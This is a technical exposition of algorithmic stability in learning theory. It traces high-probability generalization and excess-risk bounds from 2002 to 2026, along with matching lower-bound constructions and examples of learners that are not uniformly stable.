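Feldman and Vondrák's 2019 proof starts from the previous section's block argument, in which smaller blocks have the same β and a smaller stability term but more sampling error. To compensate, the proof also shrinks the range of the losses.

For any fixed point z, McDiarmid's inequality implies that the loss at z is usually within about β√m of its average over all training samples. This average contributes only sampling error to the generalization gap, and subtracting it leaves losses that usually lie in a range of order β√m.

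If β = M/√m, that range, β√m, is M, which is no improvement. But in blocks of m/4 examples the range is β√(m/4) = M/2. The block problem has a quarter of the examples and half the range, so β is again the range divided by the square root of the sample size. We can therefore repeat the step until the blocks contain only a few examples, which takes on the order of log m rounds. Subtracting the averaged loss adds a sampling error of order β in every round, because the range and the square root of the block size both halve. These errors add up to order β·log m, and a more careful count of the rare exceptions gives the other factor, log(m/δ).

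Most of the technical work deals with those exceptions, the few samples on which the loss falls outside the range and has to be cut off. This can shift the model's average loss, and correcting the shift can double β. Repeating this correction over many rounds would give a bound of order β · 2^(c√log m) for some constant c. Feldman and Vondrák instead move the cut-off points slightly with each sample, which preserves both the average and β.

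For the regularized learners above, with convex 1-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball, the newer bound limits the excess risk to a constant times log(m/δ)/√m with probability 1 − δ. The 2018 bound gave only a rate of m^(−1/3).

### The 2020 proof: the same cost at every level

Bousquet and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a 2020 conference, found a much shorter proof and removed part of the logarithm. They work with moments. The p-th moment norm of a random quantity X is

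‖X‖_p = (E|X|^p)^(1/p).

At p = 2, ‖X‖_p is the root mean square of X, and larger values of p give more weight to rare, large values of X. By Markov's inequality, |X| is at most e·‖X‖_p with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). Setting p = ln(1/δ) therefore turns a bound on ‖X‖_p into a bound on |X| that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, with √p becoming √ln(1/δ) and p becoming ln(1/δ).

As in the previous section, m times the gap is within 2βm of a sum g₁ + … + g_m. Each gᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ, and replacing any other example changes gᵢ by at most 2β.

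With eight examples, the term g₁ depends on all of them. We can average it over z₂, then also over z₃ and z₄, and finally over z₅ to z₈. The final average depends only on z₁, and g₁ equals this average plus three corrections, one for each round of averaging. The other terms work the same way, following a scheme that splits the sample into halves, quarters and single examples. The eight final averages are independent, so a version of Hoeffding's inequality applies to them and gives the sampling error.

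The corrections take more care. Consider the level at which two blocks of b examples merge:

1. Each correction comes from averaging over b examples, each of which can move gᵢ by at most 2β. McDiarmid's inequality bounds its p-th moment norm by a constant times β√(pb).
2. Once we fix the examples outside a block, the b corrections inside it are independent and average to zero. Their sum is therefore larger than a single correction by a factor of only about √(pb), which makes it of order βpb.
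3. There are m/b blocks. Adding their bounds gives βpm, and b has dropped out.

With 1,024 examples, for instance, the lowest level has 1,024 blocks that contribute about βp each, and the highest has two blocks that contribute about 512βp each. Each level therefore contributes about 1,024βp. There are ten levels, or log₂ m in general, so the total is about βpm·log₂ m. Dividing by m gives a stability term of order βp·log m.

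The last step adds up the levels as if all of them could be at their worst on the same samples. This is too pessimistic at p = 2, where the covariance argument of the previous section gives a bound of order β + M/√m without a logarithm. Bousquet and colleagues hoped that the logarithm would also go away for larger p, but left the question open.

### The August 2026 proof: all examples at once

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen answered the question in August 2026. For every p ≥ 2, they proved that

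‖R − R_emp‖_p ≤ 33pβ + M · √(2p/m).

Their proof, which has no levels, begins by splitting each gᵢ into its average given zᵢ and a remainder hᵢ. The averages are independent and account for the sampling term M·√(2p/m). Each hᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ when the other examples are fixed, and also over the other examples when zᵢ is fixed.

**Random signs.** Suppose for now that each example is a fair random sign εᵢ, equal to 1 or −1. Since hᵢ averages to zero over εᵢ, it equals εᵢ·qᵢ, where qᵢ depends only on the other signs. Let F be the sum of the hᵢ. The aim is to show that, for some t of order 1/(βm), the average of exp(t|F|) stays below a constant independent of m. Then |F| exceeds p/t, which is of order βpm, with probability at most of order e^(−p).

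A bound on the exponential function reduces this to two quantities. One involves the sum of the squares hᵢ², which McDiarmid's inequality controls. The other is the average of a product,

E[(1 + ε₁a₁)(1 + ε₂a₂) ··· (1 + ε_m a_m)],

where aᵢ is a small multiple of qᵢ. If the aᵢ were constants, this average would be exactly 1, because the signs are independent. But each aᵢ depends on the other signs, and m slightly dependent factors could in principle multiply to something huge.

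Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen rule this out by reading the average as a count. For each position i, draw a threshold uᵢ uniformly between −1 and 1. Define a random map that sends a sign vector x to a new vector, whose i-th sign is 1 if uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x) and −1 otherwise. The map leaves x where it is with probability

(1 + x₁a₁(x))/2 · … · (1 + x_m a_m(x))/2.

Summing this over all 2^m sign vectors gives the expected number of fixed points, which equals the average product above. If the aᵢ are constants, the map sends every vector to the same vector, so it has one fixed point.

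It remains to show that the map rarely has many fixed points. Suppose x is a fixed point and y differs from it in s positions. For y to be a fixed point too, the threshold in each of those positions must lie between aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(y). By stability, these two numbers differ by at most a small multiple of s/m, so the probability that all s thresholds lie in these intervals is at most (constant · s/m)^s. There are at most (em/s)^s such vectors y. Multiplying the two bounds cancels m and s inside the brackets and leaves r^s, where r is about 0.84 for the value of t used in the proof. Summing over s therefore gives a finite bound that does not depend on the number of examples m. With the paper's constants, the expected number of fixed points is below 7.

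A second sample lets us extend the bound for signs to general data. We draw z₁′, …, z_m′ independently from the same distribution and toss a fair coin for each i to decide whether zᵢ or zᵢ′ enters the training sample. With both samples fixed, only the m coins are random, so the bound for signs applies. The averages over the coins need a small correction, which we again bound with McDiarmid's inequality. Altogether, the remainders contribute at most 32pβ to the gap. Replacing the gap by the sum of the gᵢ added another 2β, so the total is at most 33pβ for p ≥ 2.

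The 2018 bound follows from this one up to a constant factor. The gap never exceeds M, so only the smaller of M and βp matters, and the smaller of two positive numbers is at most the square root of their product, √(Mβp). Bousquet and colleagues had used the same observation to recover the 2018 bound with an extra factor of √log m.

The new bound also allows a better choice of λ. For the same regularized learners, the stability term is now of order log(1/δ)/(λm), and the error added by the penalty is of order λ. Setting λ = √(log(1/δ)/m) balances the two, so the excess risk is of order √(log(1/δ)/m) with high probability. This matches the order of the sampling error and, for a fixed δ, the 1/√m rate of the average excess risk.

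### Vectors, random seeds and variance

In November 2026 the same two researchers published a longer paper, *Algorithmic Stability I*, with a different proof. It estimates the influence of all pairs of examples through a single weighted average, and it gives

‖R − R_emp‖_p ≤ 31pβ + 4M · √(p/m).

For ordinary losses the constants have hardly changed, but the new proof also works for vectors of any dimension, even infinite, with the same constants. It can therefore be applied to gradients. On a nonconvex problem, an optimizer may stop where the gradient of the training loss is close to zero, but the gradient of the risk may not be small there. If replacing one example changes the gradient at every point by at most β, the difference between the two gradients obeys the same kind of bound, without the log m factor in earlier results.

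The earlier result on the root mean square gap over random seeds follows from the same generality, because a seed-dependent loss is a function of the seed, and functions with a finite mean square behave like vectors.

The November paper also replaces M in the sampling term with the standard deviation of the learned model's loss on new examples, plus a smaller term of order M·log(1/δ)/m. For losses between 0 and 1, a model with risk R has a loss variance of at most R(1 − R). A risk of 1% therefore gives a variance of at most 0.0099, compared with 0.25 in the worst case, and the main sampling term shrinks by a factor of about five. The paper also bounds excess risk under further assumptions about the loss.

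### A learner whose gap is of order β + M/√m

None of these proofs can do better than order β. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed a learner for which

R − R_emp ≥ β/4 + M/(32√m)

on at least 3/64 of all samples, or about 4.7%. The construction exists for every m and every β up to M.

The original example uses vectors in 4m² perpendicular directions, but it can be restated with bus rides. Suppose there are 4m² bus routes. On half of them, every bus is either M/4 early or M/4 late, and on the other half, either M/2 early or M/2 late. Early and late are equally likely, so the record doesn't help to predict whether the next bus will be early or late. The learner uses the record anyway. If most recorded buses on a route were late, it predicts a delay of β/4 where buses are off by M/4, and β/2 where they are off by M/2. If most were early, it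 predicts the same amount early, and otherwise it predicts that the bus will be on time. Replacing one ride changes a prediction by at most β, from β/2 late to β/2 early, so the uniform stability is at most β.

On new rides, leaning helps as often as it hurts, so the risk is always 3M/8. But there are so many routes that most training samples contain no route twice. In those samples, the learner leans the right way on every recorded ride, which lowers the training loss by at least β/4.

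The sampling error comes from the two kinds of route. On at least 3/32 of samples, the routes with small deviations outnumber the others by at least √m/2, which lowers the training loss by a further M/(32√m). Liu and Lu show that at least half of these samples contain no repeated route, so at least 3/64 of all samples have both properties.

A theorem that uses only β and M can therefore guarantee a vanishing gap if and only if β tends to zero. The condition is sufficient because, at any fixed δ, the August 2026 bound tends to zero whenever β does. It is also necessary. If β stays above some b > 0 for arbitrarily large samples, then at each of those sample sizes the learner of Liu and Lu has a gap of at least b/4 on at least 4.7% of samples, which rules out the guarantee. A particular learner with a large β may still generalize, but proving this would require another property of the learner.

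### Why simple constructions do not give the factor log(1/δ)

Liu and Lu's bound holds at one failure probability δ, and they left open how it depends on δ when δ is small. In the upper bound, the stability term grows as log(1/δ), faster than the sampling error, which grows as √log(1/δ). It was unclear whether any learner's generalization gap has such heavy tails.

Bousquet and colleagues had come close. They used random signs to construct terms gᵢ that satisfy every condition in their proof and whose sum has a p-th moment norm of order βpm + M√(pm). Dividing by m shows that their method could not give a bound of smaller order than βp. But a single term in this example can be of order βm, which is √m when β = 1/√m, while the terms of a real learner with losses between 0 and M never exceed M.

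The late-bus learner, which has β = 1/√m and predicts c = 1/2 + √m · (s − 1/2) from the fraction s of late buses, shows the problem with turning this example into a learner. Without the cut-off at 0 and 1, its gap on fair-coin data would be 2√m · (s − 1/2)². In roughly a fraction e^(−p) of samples, s differs from one half by about √(p/(2m)), so the gap would be p/√m = βp. But the losses must stay between 0 and 1, so the cut-off is necessary, and it takes effect as soon as s is one standard deviation from one half. Beyond that point, the gap is only |s − 1/2|, or about √(p/(2m)), which is ordinary sampling error.

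Dewasurendra explains that this is not specific to the example. Such a learner needs predictions that vary by about β√(pm), and these reach the limit M when p is about M²/(β²m). Above that value of p, βp would exceed the sampling error M√(p/m), so the cut-off removes exactly the part of the tail that the example is meant to show.

### Rare features

In August 2026 Dewasurendra found a construction that avoids the cut-off. Each example has a very long list of features, which are independent fair random signs. The loss is the absolute error, and the label is always 0, so the features carry no information about it.

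For each feature, the learner counts how many more plus signs than minus signs appear in the training sample. This lead is usually of order √m. A lead of m/4, which requires 62.5% plus signs, has a probability q that shrinks exponentially with m. But with about 8e^(−p/2)/q features, at least one reaches such a lead with probability of order e^(−p/2).

The learner gives zero weight to every feature whose lead is below a threshold just under m/4. Above the threshold, a feature's weight rises by β/2 for each unit of lead, up to βp/16. Replacing one example changes any lead by at most 2, and so changes any weight by at most β. The prediction depends only on the largest weighted signs, so these changes do not add up across features.

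Suppose one feature has reached the full weight. The learner then predicts a lower value on examples where this feature is plus and a higher value where it is minus. On new examples, plus and minus are equally common, so the risk does not change. In the training sample, the feature is plus at least 62.5% of the time, so the training loss falls by a constant fraction of the weight. The gap is therefore of order βp.

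The late-bus learner would have needed a weight of β√(pm), because the imbalance it uses is only about √(p/m). Dewasurendra's learner uses an imbalance of constant size, so a weight of order βp is enough. This weight fits within the range of the loss as long as βp is below M, and beyond that point the bound on the gap is M anyway.

To cover all failure probabilities with one learner, Dewasurendra uses several groups of features, with maximum weights that grow by a factor of four from group to group. Groups with smaller weights may also become active, but they are too weak to cancel the effect, and groups with larger weights rarely do. A further random sign adds the sampling error, and a component that memorizes examples, much like Liu and Lu's learner, covers larger values of δ. For this single learner, and for every p from 1 up to a constant times m,

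R − R_emp ≥ c · min{M, βp + M · √(p/m)} with probability at least e^(−p),

where c is a positive constant. Setting p = ln(1/δ) gives the upper bound again, up to the constant.

*Algorithmic Stability I* contains another construction of this kind, which works for every sample size and every p ≥ 1, with c = 1/256. So the order of the worst case is now known exactly, although the constant is 31 in the upper bound on the moments and only 1/256 in the lower bound on the tail.

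Nobody would train the learner in Dewasurendra's construction, which needs about 10^55 features for 4,096 examples. Dewasurendra does not claim that every such construction must be this large, and points out that convexity or a small number of dimensions may lead to lighter tails. But a proof of lighter tails has to use that extra structure, because the common method of computing β for an optimizer and inserting it into a general theorem cannot avoid the factor log(1/δ).

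The heavy tail matters only at extreme failure probabilities. When β = 1/√m and M = 1, a stable learner can have a gap of constant size with probability e^(−√m). For a model fixed in advance, the probability of such a gap is exponentially small in m rather than √m. With 10,000 examples, e^(−√m) is about 10^(−43).

### What the bounds give in numbers

The table compares the bounds for M = 1, β = 1/√m and δ = 0.05. For the moment bounds, it uses p = ln 20 (about 3) and multiplies the norm by e. It omits the 2019 theorem because the theorem's constant is unspecified.

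| Bound on the gap | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 | m = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 theorem | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 2002 proof on blocks | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| 2018 mean square and Chebyshev | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.0019 |
| 2020 moment bound | 39 | 5.6 | 0.75 |
| August 2026 moment bound | 2.8 | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| Model fixed in advance | 0.012 | 0.0012 | 0.00012 |

The August 2026 bound has the best possible order, but it becomes informative only at about 76,000 examples. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also state a version for every δ between 0 and 1, which uses a slightly larger p and gives 4.6, 0.46 and 0.046. Using the November paper's constants lowers the figures in the table by less than 2%.

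Older bounds with worse rates can therefore be the better choice. The block version of the 2002 proof shrinks only as m^(−1/4), but at δ = 0.05 it stays below the August 2026 bound up to about 40 million examples. At the same δ, the mean-square bound is about 15 times smaller than the August 2026 bound at every sample size. At β = 1/√m, the August 2026 bound is smaller than the mean-square bound only when δ is below about one in 50,000.

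The true worst-case gap at δ = 0.05 is probably far below most of these figures. For 10,000 examples, it is at most 0.19 by the mean-square bound. It is at least 0.008, because a fixed model whose loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a gap above 0.008 on more than 5% of samples.

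## What does stability of order 1/m mean for a learner, and what does it still gain?

If β is at most k/m for some constant k, each training example's influence on the losses is at most k times an equal share. A learner that responds to its data cannot have β of smaller order than 1/m. Compared with β of order 1/√m, this stability usually improves the generalization gap by only a constant factor. It improves excess risk more, because excess risk can then fall as 1/m.

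### A learner that responds to data cannot beat 1/m

Take two samples of size m, and suppose that the models trained on them have losses that differ by D at some point z. Turn one sample into the other by replacing one example at a time. This takes at most m steps, and together they change the loss at z by D, so at least one step changes it by D/m or more. The samples before and after that step differ in one example, so

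β ≥ D/m.

D cannot be small for a useful learner. In the late-bus example with the absolute loss, suppose the learner has a risk of at most 0.1 both on a route where every bus is late (y = 1) and on one where every bus is on time (y = 0). After training on m late buses, its loss at a late bus is at most 0.1. After training on m on-time buses, it predicts at most 0.1, so its loss at a late bus is at least 0.9. So D is at least 0.8, and β is at least 0.8/m. Feldman and Vondrak therefore call order 1/m the optimal level of stability for non-trivial learners with losses between 0 and 1.

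A learner can have a smaller β only if the data affect its predictions less as the record grows. If s is the fraction of late buses in the record, a learner that predicts 1/2 + (s − 1/2)/m has β = 1/m². But its prediction stays within 1/(2m) of one half, whatever the record contains.

### How many examples can swing a prediction

The same argument limits how easily a few examples can change the model. Moving a loss from 0 to M, its whole range, takes at least M/β replacements. Each example's equal share of influence would be M/m. If β is k times that share, at least a fraction 1/k of the sample must be replaced to move the loss that far.

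The regularized late-bus learner with λ = 0.4 has β = 2.5/m. Moving its prediction from 0 to 1 means changing 40% of the record, however long the record is. With λ = 1/√m, β is 1/√m, so one example can count √m times as much as an equal share of 1/m. Given 10,000 buses, this learner predicts 0 if 4,950 were late and 1 if 5,050 were, so changing 1% of the record is enough to move the prediction from 0 to 1, and with a million buses that figure falls to 0.1%.

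β describes the worst case, so one example can have less influence than this on some records. If 90% of 10,000 recorded buses were late, the same learner predicts 1, and changing any single entry does not change its prediction.

### Training error and leave-one-out error nearly agree

Bousquet and Elisseeff noted that the training error and the leave-one-out error are very close for very stable learners, even though many people regard the first as far too optimistic and the second as almost unbiased. The leave-one-out error tests each example on a model trained without it. Both errors average the losses at the same m points, so if removing an example changes any loss by at most some amount, the two errors differ by at most that amount.

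For the commuter's mean predictor under the absolute loss, each leave-one-out loss is exactly m/(m − 1) times the corresponding training loss. With 250 rides and a training error of six minutes, the leave-one-out error is about 1.4 seconds larger, so the commuter would learn almost nothing new by training 250 more models to compute it.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's explanation was that their learners minimize a penalized training error, which makes the training error less optimistic. By contrast, consider a learner that stores every training ride and predicts "on time" for any other ride. If a fair coin decides whether each ride is on time, this learner's training error is 0 and its leave-one-out error is about 1/2.

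Replacement stability alone does not bound the effect of removing an example. But replacing each omitted example with a fresh draw, as in Feldman and Vondrak's proof, gives a variant of the leave-one-out error that is within β of the training error on every sample.

The two errors can agree closely without either being an accurate estimate of the risk. The printed timetable ignores the record, so its two errors are identical, and both differ from the risk by the same sampling error.

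### Why the gap gains only a constant

The covariance argument bounded the root-mean-square gap by 4β + M/(2√m). The table gives this bound for M = 1.

| β | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√m | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| 1/m | 0.0054 | 0.000504 |
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

Improving β from 1/√m to 1/m reduces the bound by a factor of eight or nine, and never by more than nine. Making the model completely independent of the data reduces the bound by another 7% at 10,000 examples and by less than 1% at a million.

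Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) observed in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* that high-probability bounds on the gap stop improving once β is below M/√m, because the sampling error remains. Reducing β further helps slightly when the failure probability δ is very small, because the stability term in the optimal bound grows as log(1/δ) and the sampling error only as √log(1/δ). The ratio of these two factors is about 4.6 when δ is one in a billion, and it does not grow with m.

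### Excess risk can avoid the sampling error

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's loss on the sample and its loss on new data. An unusually easy or hard sample affects excess risk less, because excess risk is the difference between two models' losses on new data.

Suppose that one bus in five is late and the loss is (c − y)². The prediction with the lowest training loss is c = s, and the best prediction is 0.2. Writing e = s − 0.2, we get

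gap = 2e² − 0.6e and excess risk = e².

With 10,000 buses, e is typically about 0.004, so the gap is about 0.0024 in size and the excess risk is 0.000016. Extra late buses in the record raise the training loss of the learned prediction by 0.6e − e² and that of the best prediction by 0.6e. The shared 0.6e makes up most of the gap, but it cancels when we compare the two predictions.

The same cancellation works for any learner that minimizes the training loss exactly. Let w* be the model with the lowest risk in the class. The learned model's training loss is no higher than that of w*, so

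excess risk ≤ (gap of the learned model) − (gap of w*).

The gap of w* is zero on average because w* does not depend on the sample. The learned model's average gap is at most β, so its average excess risk is also at most β, with no term of order 1/√m.

If every loss is μ-strongly convex and ρ-Lipschitz in the weights, the curvature argument for regularized learners gives β ≤ 2ρ²/(μm). In 2009, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues proved a bound of this order on the average excess risk in *Stochastic Convex Optimization*. They also showed that uniform convergence, which bounds the gap for all models at once, can fail for convex problems that are still learnable, so it would not have given them this result.

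Markov's inequality turns the average into a bound of 2ρ²/(μmδ) that holds with probability 1 − δ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked whether log(1/δ) could replace 1/δ without worsening the rate. A high-probability bound on the gap could not settle this, because it reintroduces the sampling error.

### The Bernstein condition

The answer uses a link between how much better one model is than another and how noisy their comparison is. The Bernstein condition requires a constant B such that, for every model w in the class,

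variance of ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w*, z) ≤ B · (R(w) − R(w*)).

A model that is nearly as good as w* must therefore have nearly the same loss as w* on most examples. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy used a slightly stricter version, with the mean square instead of the variance. Both versions allow several best models, and w* can then depend on w.

Let p be the chance that a bus is late. Under the squared loss, predicting c instead of p changes the loss by (c − p)(c + p − 2y). This difference has variance 4p(1 − p)(c − p)², and the excess risk is (c − p)². The condition therefore holds with B = 4p(1 − p), which is at most 1.

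Under the absolute loss, no single B works for every p. If p = 0.51, always predicting "on time" instead of "late" raises the risk by only 0.02. But the two predictions disagree on every bus, so their losses always differ by 1 or −1, and the difference has a variance close to 1. B must then be about 50, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1/2.

Strong convexity rules this out. If w is at distance d from w*, their losses differ by at most ρd on any example, so the mean square difference is at most ρ²d². The excess risk of w is at least μd²/2, so the mean square difference is at most B = 2ρ²/μ times the excess risk.

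### How the condition shrinks the sampling error

As in the proofs of the gap bounds, stability limits the effect of the model's dependence on the data to order β · log(1/δ). This leaves a fixed function, the loss averaged over all possible training samples, and the proof subtracts the loss of w* from it. The variance of this difference is at most B times the average excess risk, and that risk is at most β when the learner minimizes the training loss exactly.

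Bernstein's inequality refines Hoeffding's by using the variance V of a bounded quantity, which gives a sampling error of order √(V · log(1/δ)/m) + M · log(1/δ)/m. Setting V = Bβ gives the bound in *Algorithmic Stability I*, up to constants:

excess risk ≤ β · log(1/δ) + √(Bβ · log(1/δ)/m) + M · log(1/δ)/m.

If β is of order 1/√m, the square-root term falls as m^(−3/4), but the term β · log(1/δ) keeps the whole bound at order 1/√m. Because the sampling error is this small, improving β to order 1/m improves the whole bound to order 1/m.

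For strongly convex Lipschitz losses, B and the largest possible difference in loss from w* are both at most 2ρ²/μ. Every term is then of order ρ²/(μm), apart from the factors involving δ. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy proved a bound of order ρ² · log(m) · log(1/δ)/(μm) in 2021, which answered the 2009 question up to the factor log m. *Algorithmic Stability I* later removed that factor:

excess risk ≤ 1310 · (ρ²/(μm)) · (2 + ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

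The result doesn't require smooth losses or a limit on the number of weights. Because its constant is large, its bound is smaller than the one from Markov's inequality only when δ is below about 1 in 7,000.

### What the fast rate requires

To keep the excess risk at order 1/m, the learner must bring its training loss within order 1/m² of the minimum. If the training loss is Δ above the minimum, the weights can be √(2Δ/μ) away from the minimizer, which can add ρ√(2Δ/μ) to the excess risk. On losses with kinks, the projected subgradient method with a suitable weighted average reaches this accuracy after order m² steps. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy point out that on smooth losses, gradient descent needs only order log m steps.

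The curvature must also come from the loss one cares about. Sridharan, Srebro and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Fast Rates for Regularized Objectives*, showed that the objective of a support vector machine with fixed λ, which includes the penalty, converges at rate 1/m to its limit for infinite data. In the late-bus example with λ = 0.4 and p = 0.6, the penalized risk is on average about 0.6/m above its minimum, which is 0.00006 for 10,000 buses. But the ordinary excess risk stays near 0.05 because the penalty has moved the minimum. Choosing λ = 1/√m avoids this, but 1/(λm) is then 1/√m again.

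Even with the right curvature, 1/m is the best possible rate unless the data have little noise. Under the squared loss, the average excess risk of predicting s is exactly p(1 − p)/m. If p is of order 1/m, so that a record of any length contains only a few late buses, the excess risk is of order 1/m². *Algorithmic Stability I* proves a high-probability rate of 1/m² for a wider class of low-noise problems. One version of the result assumes that replacing a training example changes the gradient of the loss at any point by at most order 1/m. Another assumes no stability and covers every minimizer of a smooth training loss that satisfies a condition related to strong convexity.

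### When the gap itself falls as 1/m

The gap can also shrink faster than 1/√m if V, the variance of the learned model's loss on new examples, is small. With its constants, the variance bound in *Algorithmic Stability I* limits the size of the gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

84βL + 2√(VL/m) + 4ML/m, where L = 2 + ln(1/δ).

V is at most MR, where R is the risk, so if β and R are both of order 1/m, the whole bound is also of order 1/m at a fixed δ.

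The regularized late-bus learner with λ = 0.4 meets both requirements on a route where every bus is late. Its β is 2.5/m, and its risk is zero because its prediction reaches the cut-off at 1. R cannot fall as 1/m on a fixed problem whose lowest attainable risk is positive.

The variance can be small even when the risk is not. Suppose each bus is independently late with probability 1/2, and the learner predicts s under the squared loss. Because s is close to 1/2, the loss on every bus is about 1/4, so the risk is also about 1/4 but the variance is small. The gap is exactly 2(s − 1/2)², which averages 1/(2m). The variance bound has the right order here, but the earlier bound of Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy does not, because it uses MR in place of V and has an extra factor of log m in the stability term.

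They also gave a version that uses the training error, which the user can observe, instead of the unknown risk. Their motivation was that modern learners often fit their training data almost perfectly. For a learner with zero training error, the gap equals the risk. With M = 1, β = 1/m and V ≤ R, solving the 2026 bound for R gives

R ≤ 109 · (2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

At δ = 0.05, this is 0.054 for 10,000 examples and 0.00054 for a million. The second figure is below 0.0012, Hoeffding's bound on the gap of a fixed model at that sample size.

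Zero training error and β of order 1/m can be hard to combine. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy note that in ridge regression, removing the penalty improves the fit but reduces stability.

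## Can the gap vanish for learners that are not uniformly stable?

Yes, the gap vanishes for many learners whose β stays at its maximum for every sample size. A β that tends to zero is sufficient for a vanishing gap but not necessary, because β measures the worst-case effect of one example, while a vanishing gap requires only that a certain average effect of one example tends to zero, however slowly.

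### Choosing between two fixed rules

Suppose the commuter considers only two rules, "always late" and "always on time", and picks the one that makes fewer mistakes on the record. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the record is split evenly and ties go to "on time", one more late bus changes the choice to "always late". The loss on every late bus then drops from 1 to 0, so β = 1 for every m. In *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, Kutin and Niyogi (2002) likewise point out that a learner that picks the classifier with the lowest training error from any finite list is not uniformly stable at any vanishing rate, unless it always picks the same one.

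The gap is small all the same. Both rules exist before the commuter sees any data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each. Allowing for two rules and for errors in both directions, the size of the gap is at most

√(ln(4/δ)/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever rule the commuter picks. For 10,000 rides and δ = 0.05, this is 0.015. With a million rules instead of two, it would be 0.030.

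A record on which one ride decides the choice can also be extremely rare. If 60% of all buses are late, a record of 10,000 rides is close enough to an even split with probability below e^(−199). Kutin and Niyogi built a theorem on this observation. They exempt an exponentially small fraction of samples and replacements. In all other cases, replacing an example may change the loss at the new example by at most k/m, and the average loss on the m − 1 shared examples by at most k/m. For large m and a suitable range of t, they then prove that

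P(|gap| > t) ≤ 4 · exp(−t²m/(1440(k + M)²)).

The commuter's choice meets this condition with k = 0 when 60% of buses are late. It does not when each bus is equally likely to be late or on time, because a single ride then determines the choice with probability of order 1/√m. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the generalization gap in both cases.

### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new ride the majority label among the k recorded rides most similar to it. One changed label can overturn a close vote, so β = 1. If the learner instead predicts the share of late votes, each neighbour contributes only 1/k of the prediction, so β = 1/k under the absolute loss. This β stays constant for a fixed k and falls as 1/√m if k = √m. Bousquet and Elisseeff list only the trivial value of β for this learner, the full range of the labels.

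The majority vote looks much more stable on average. Hypothesis stability is the average change in the loss at a new example when the learner loses one training example. For nearest neighbours, Bousquet and Elisseeff quote a bound of Devroye and Wagner's:

hypothesis stability ≤ (4/m) · √(k/(2π)).

A removed example is among the k nearest neighbours of a new ride with probability k/m. Even then, removing it can change the prediction only if the vote is nearly tied, which has probability of order 1/√k when the labels are fair coin flips. Multiplying the two shows that the removal changes the prediction with probability of order √k/m.

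Despite this, the generalization gap of the one-nearest-neighbour rule need not vanish. Every recorded ride is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero, while the risk on fair-coin buses is 1/2. Hypothesis stability measures changes at new examples, and it controls the leave-one-out error instead. If h is the hypothesis stability, Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound is

R ≤ R_loo + √((M² + 6Mmh)/(2mδ)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

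For k = 1, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.10 for 10,000 examples and 0.010 for a million. The square root grows with k, which Bousquet and Elisseeff found counterintuitive, since a vote among more neighbours seems more robust to noise. They noted that the exponential bounds for these rules do not depend on k.

### Sparse regression

Sparse methods set most weights to exactly zero. The best-known one, the Lasso, minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) proved in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that no sparse algorithm can be uniformly stable.

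A small example shows why the Lasso is not uniformly stable. The commuter has two rain sensors, each reading 1 for wet and 0 for dry, and every recorded bus was late (y = 1). Both sensors read wet on every ride but one, and on that ride only sensor A did. The Lasso then gives sensor A a weight of 1 − λ/2 and sensor B a weight of zero. If that ride is replaced with one on which only sensor B read wet, the weights swap. For a late ride with only sensor A wet, the prediction falls from 1 − λ/2 to 0, and the squared error rises from λ²/4 to 1. For λ = 0.4, β is therefore at least 0.96, however many rides are recorded. A squared penalty would divide the weight almost equally between the sensors, so replacing the ride would barely change the prediction.

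The Lasso's gap still vanishes at any fixed λ. Suppose there are d inputs, and that all inputs and targets lie between 0 and 1. Setting all weights to zero gives an objective of at most 1, so the absolute values of the learned weights add up to at most 1/λ. The squared error is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, of an input and the target, and of the target with itself. The gap is the same weighted sum of the differences between the true and sample averages of these products. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every product at once gives

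|gap| ≤ (1 + 1/λ)² · √(ln((d + 1)(d + 2)/δ)/(2m)).

With a thousand inputs, a million examples, λ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.036. The argument uses the size of the weights but not how they change when an example is changed.

### Learners that can fit any labels

A learner that can fit every possible labelling of its training inputs has the largest possible β. If one departure time in the sample has the label "on time", the trained model predicts "on time" there, so its loss at that example is 0. Retraining with that label flipped to "late" gives a model that predicts "late" there, so its loss at the original example is M.

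The conclusion is nearly the same if the learner fits every labelling only approximately. Suppose M = 1, the loss is the absolute error or counts mistakes, and the average training loss is at most t for every labelling. Draw the labels by coin tosses, pick a position at random and flip its label. Before the flip, the average loss at the original example is at most t. The labels after the flip are also distributed like coin tosses, so the new model's average loss at the flipped example is at most t too. Since the losses for the two possible labels add up to 1, the new model's average loss at the original example is at least 1 − t. The flip therefore raises the average loss there by at least 1 − 2t, so β ≥ 1 − 2t. For a learner that gets 99% of the labels right in every labelling, this bound is 0.98.

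In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks to classify CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly but were wrong on about 90% of test images, no better than guessing among ten classes. With the true labels and no explicit regularization, one of the same architectures also reached zero training error, but its test error was about 14%. Any bound that depends only on β and m is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference in test error.

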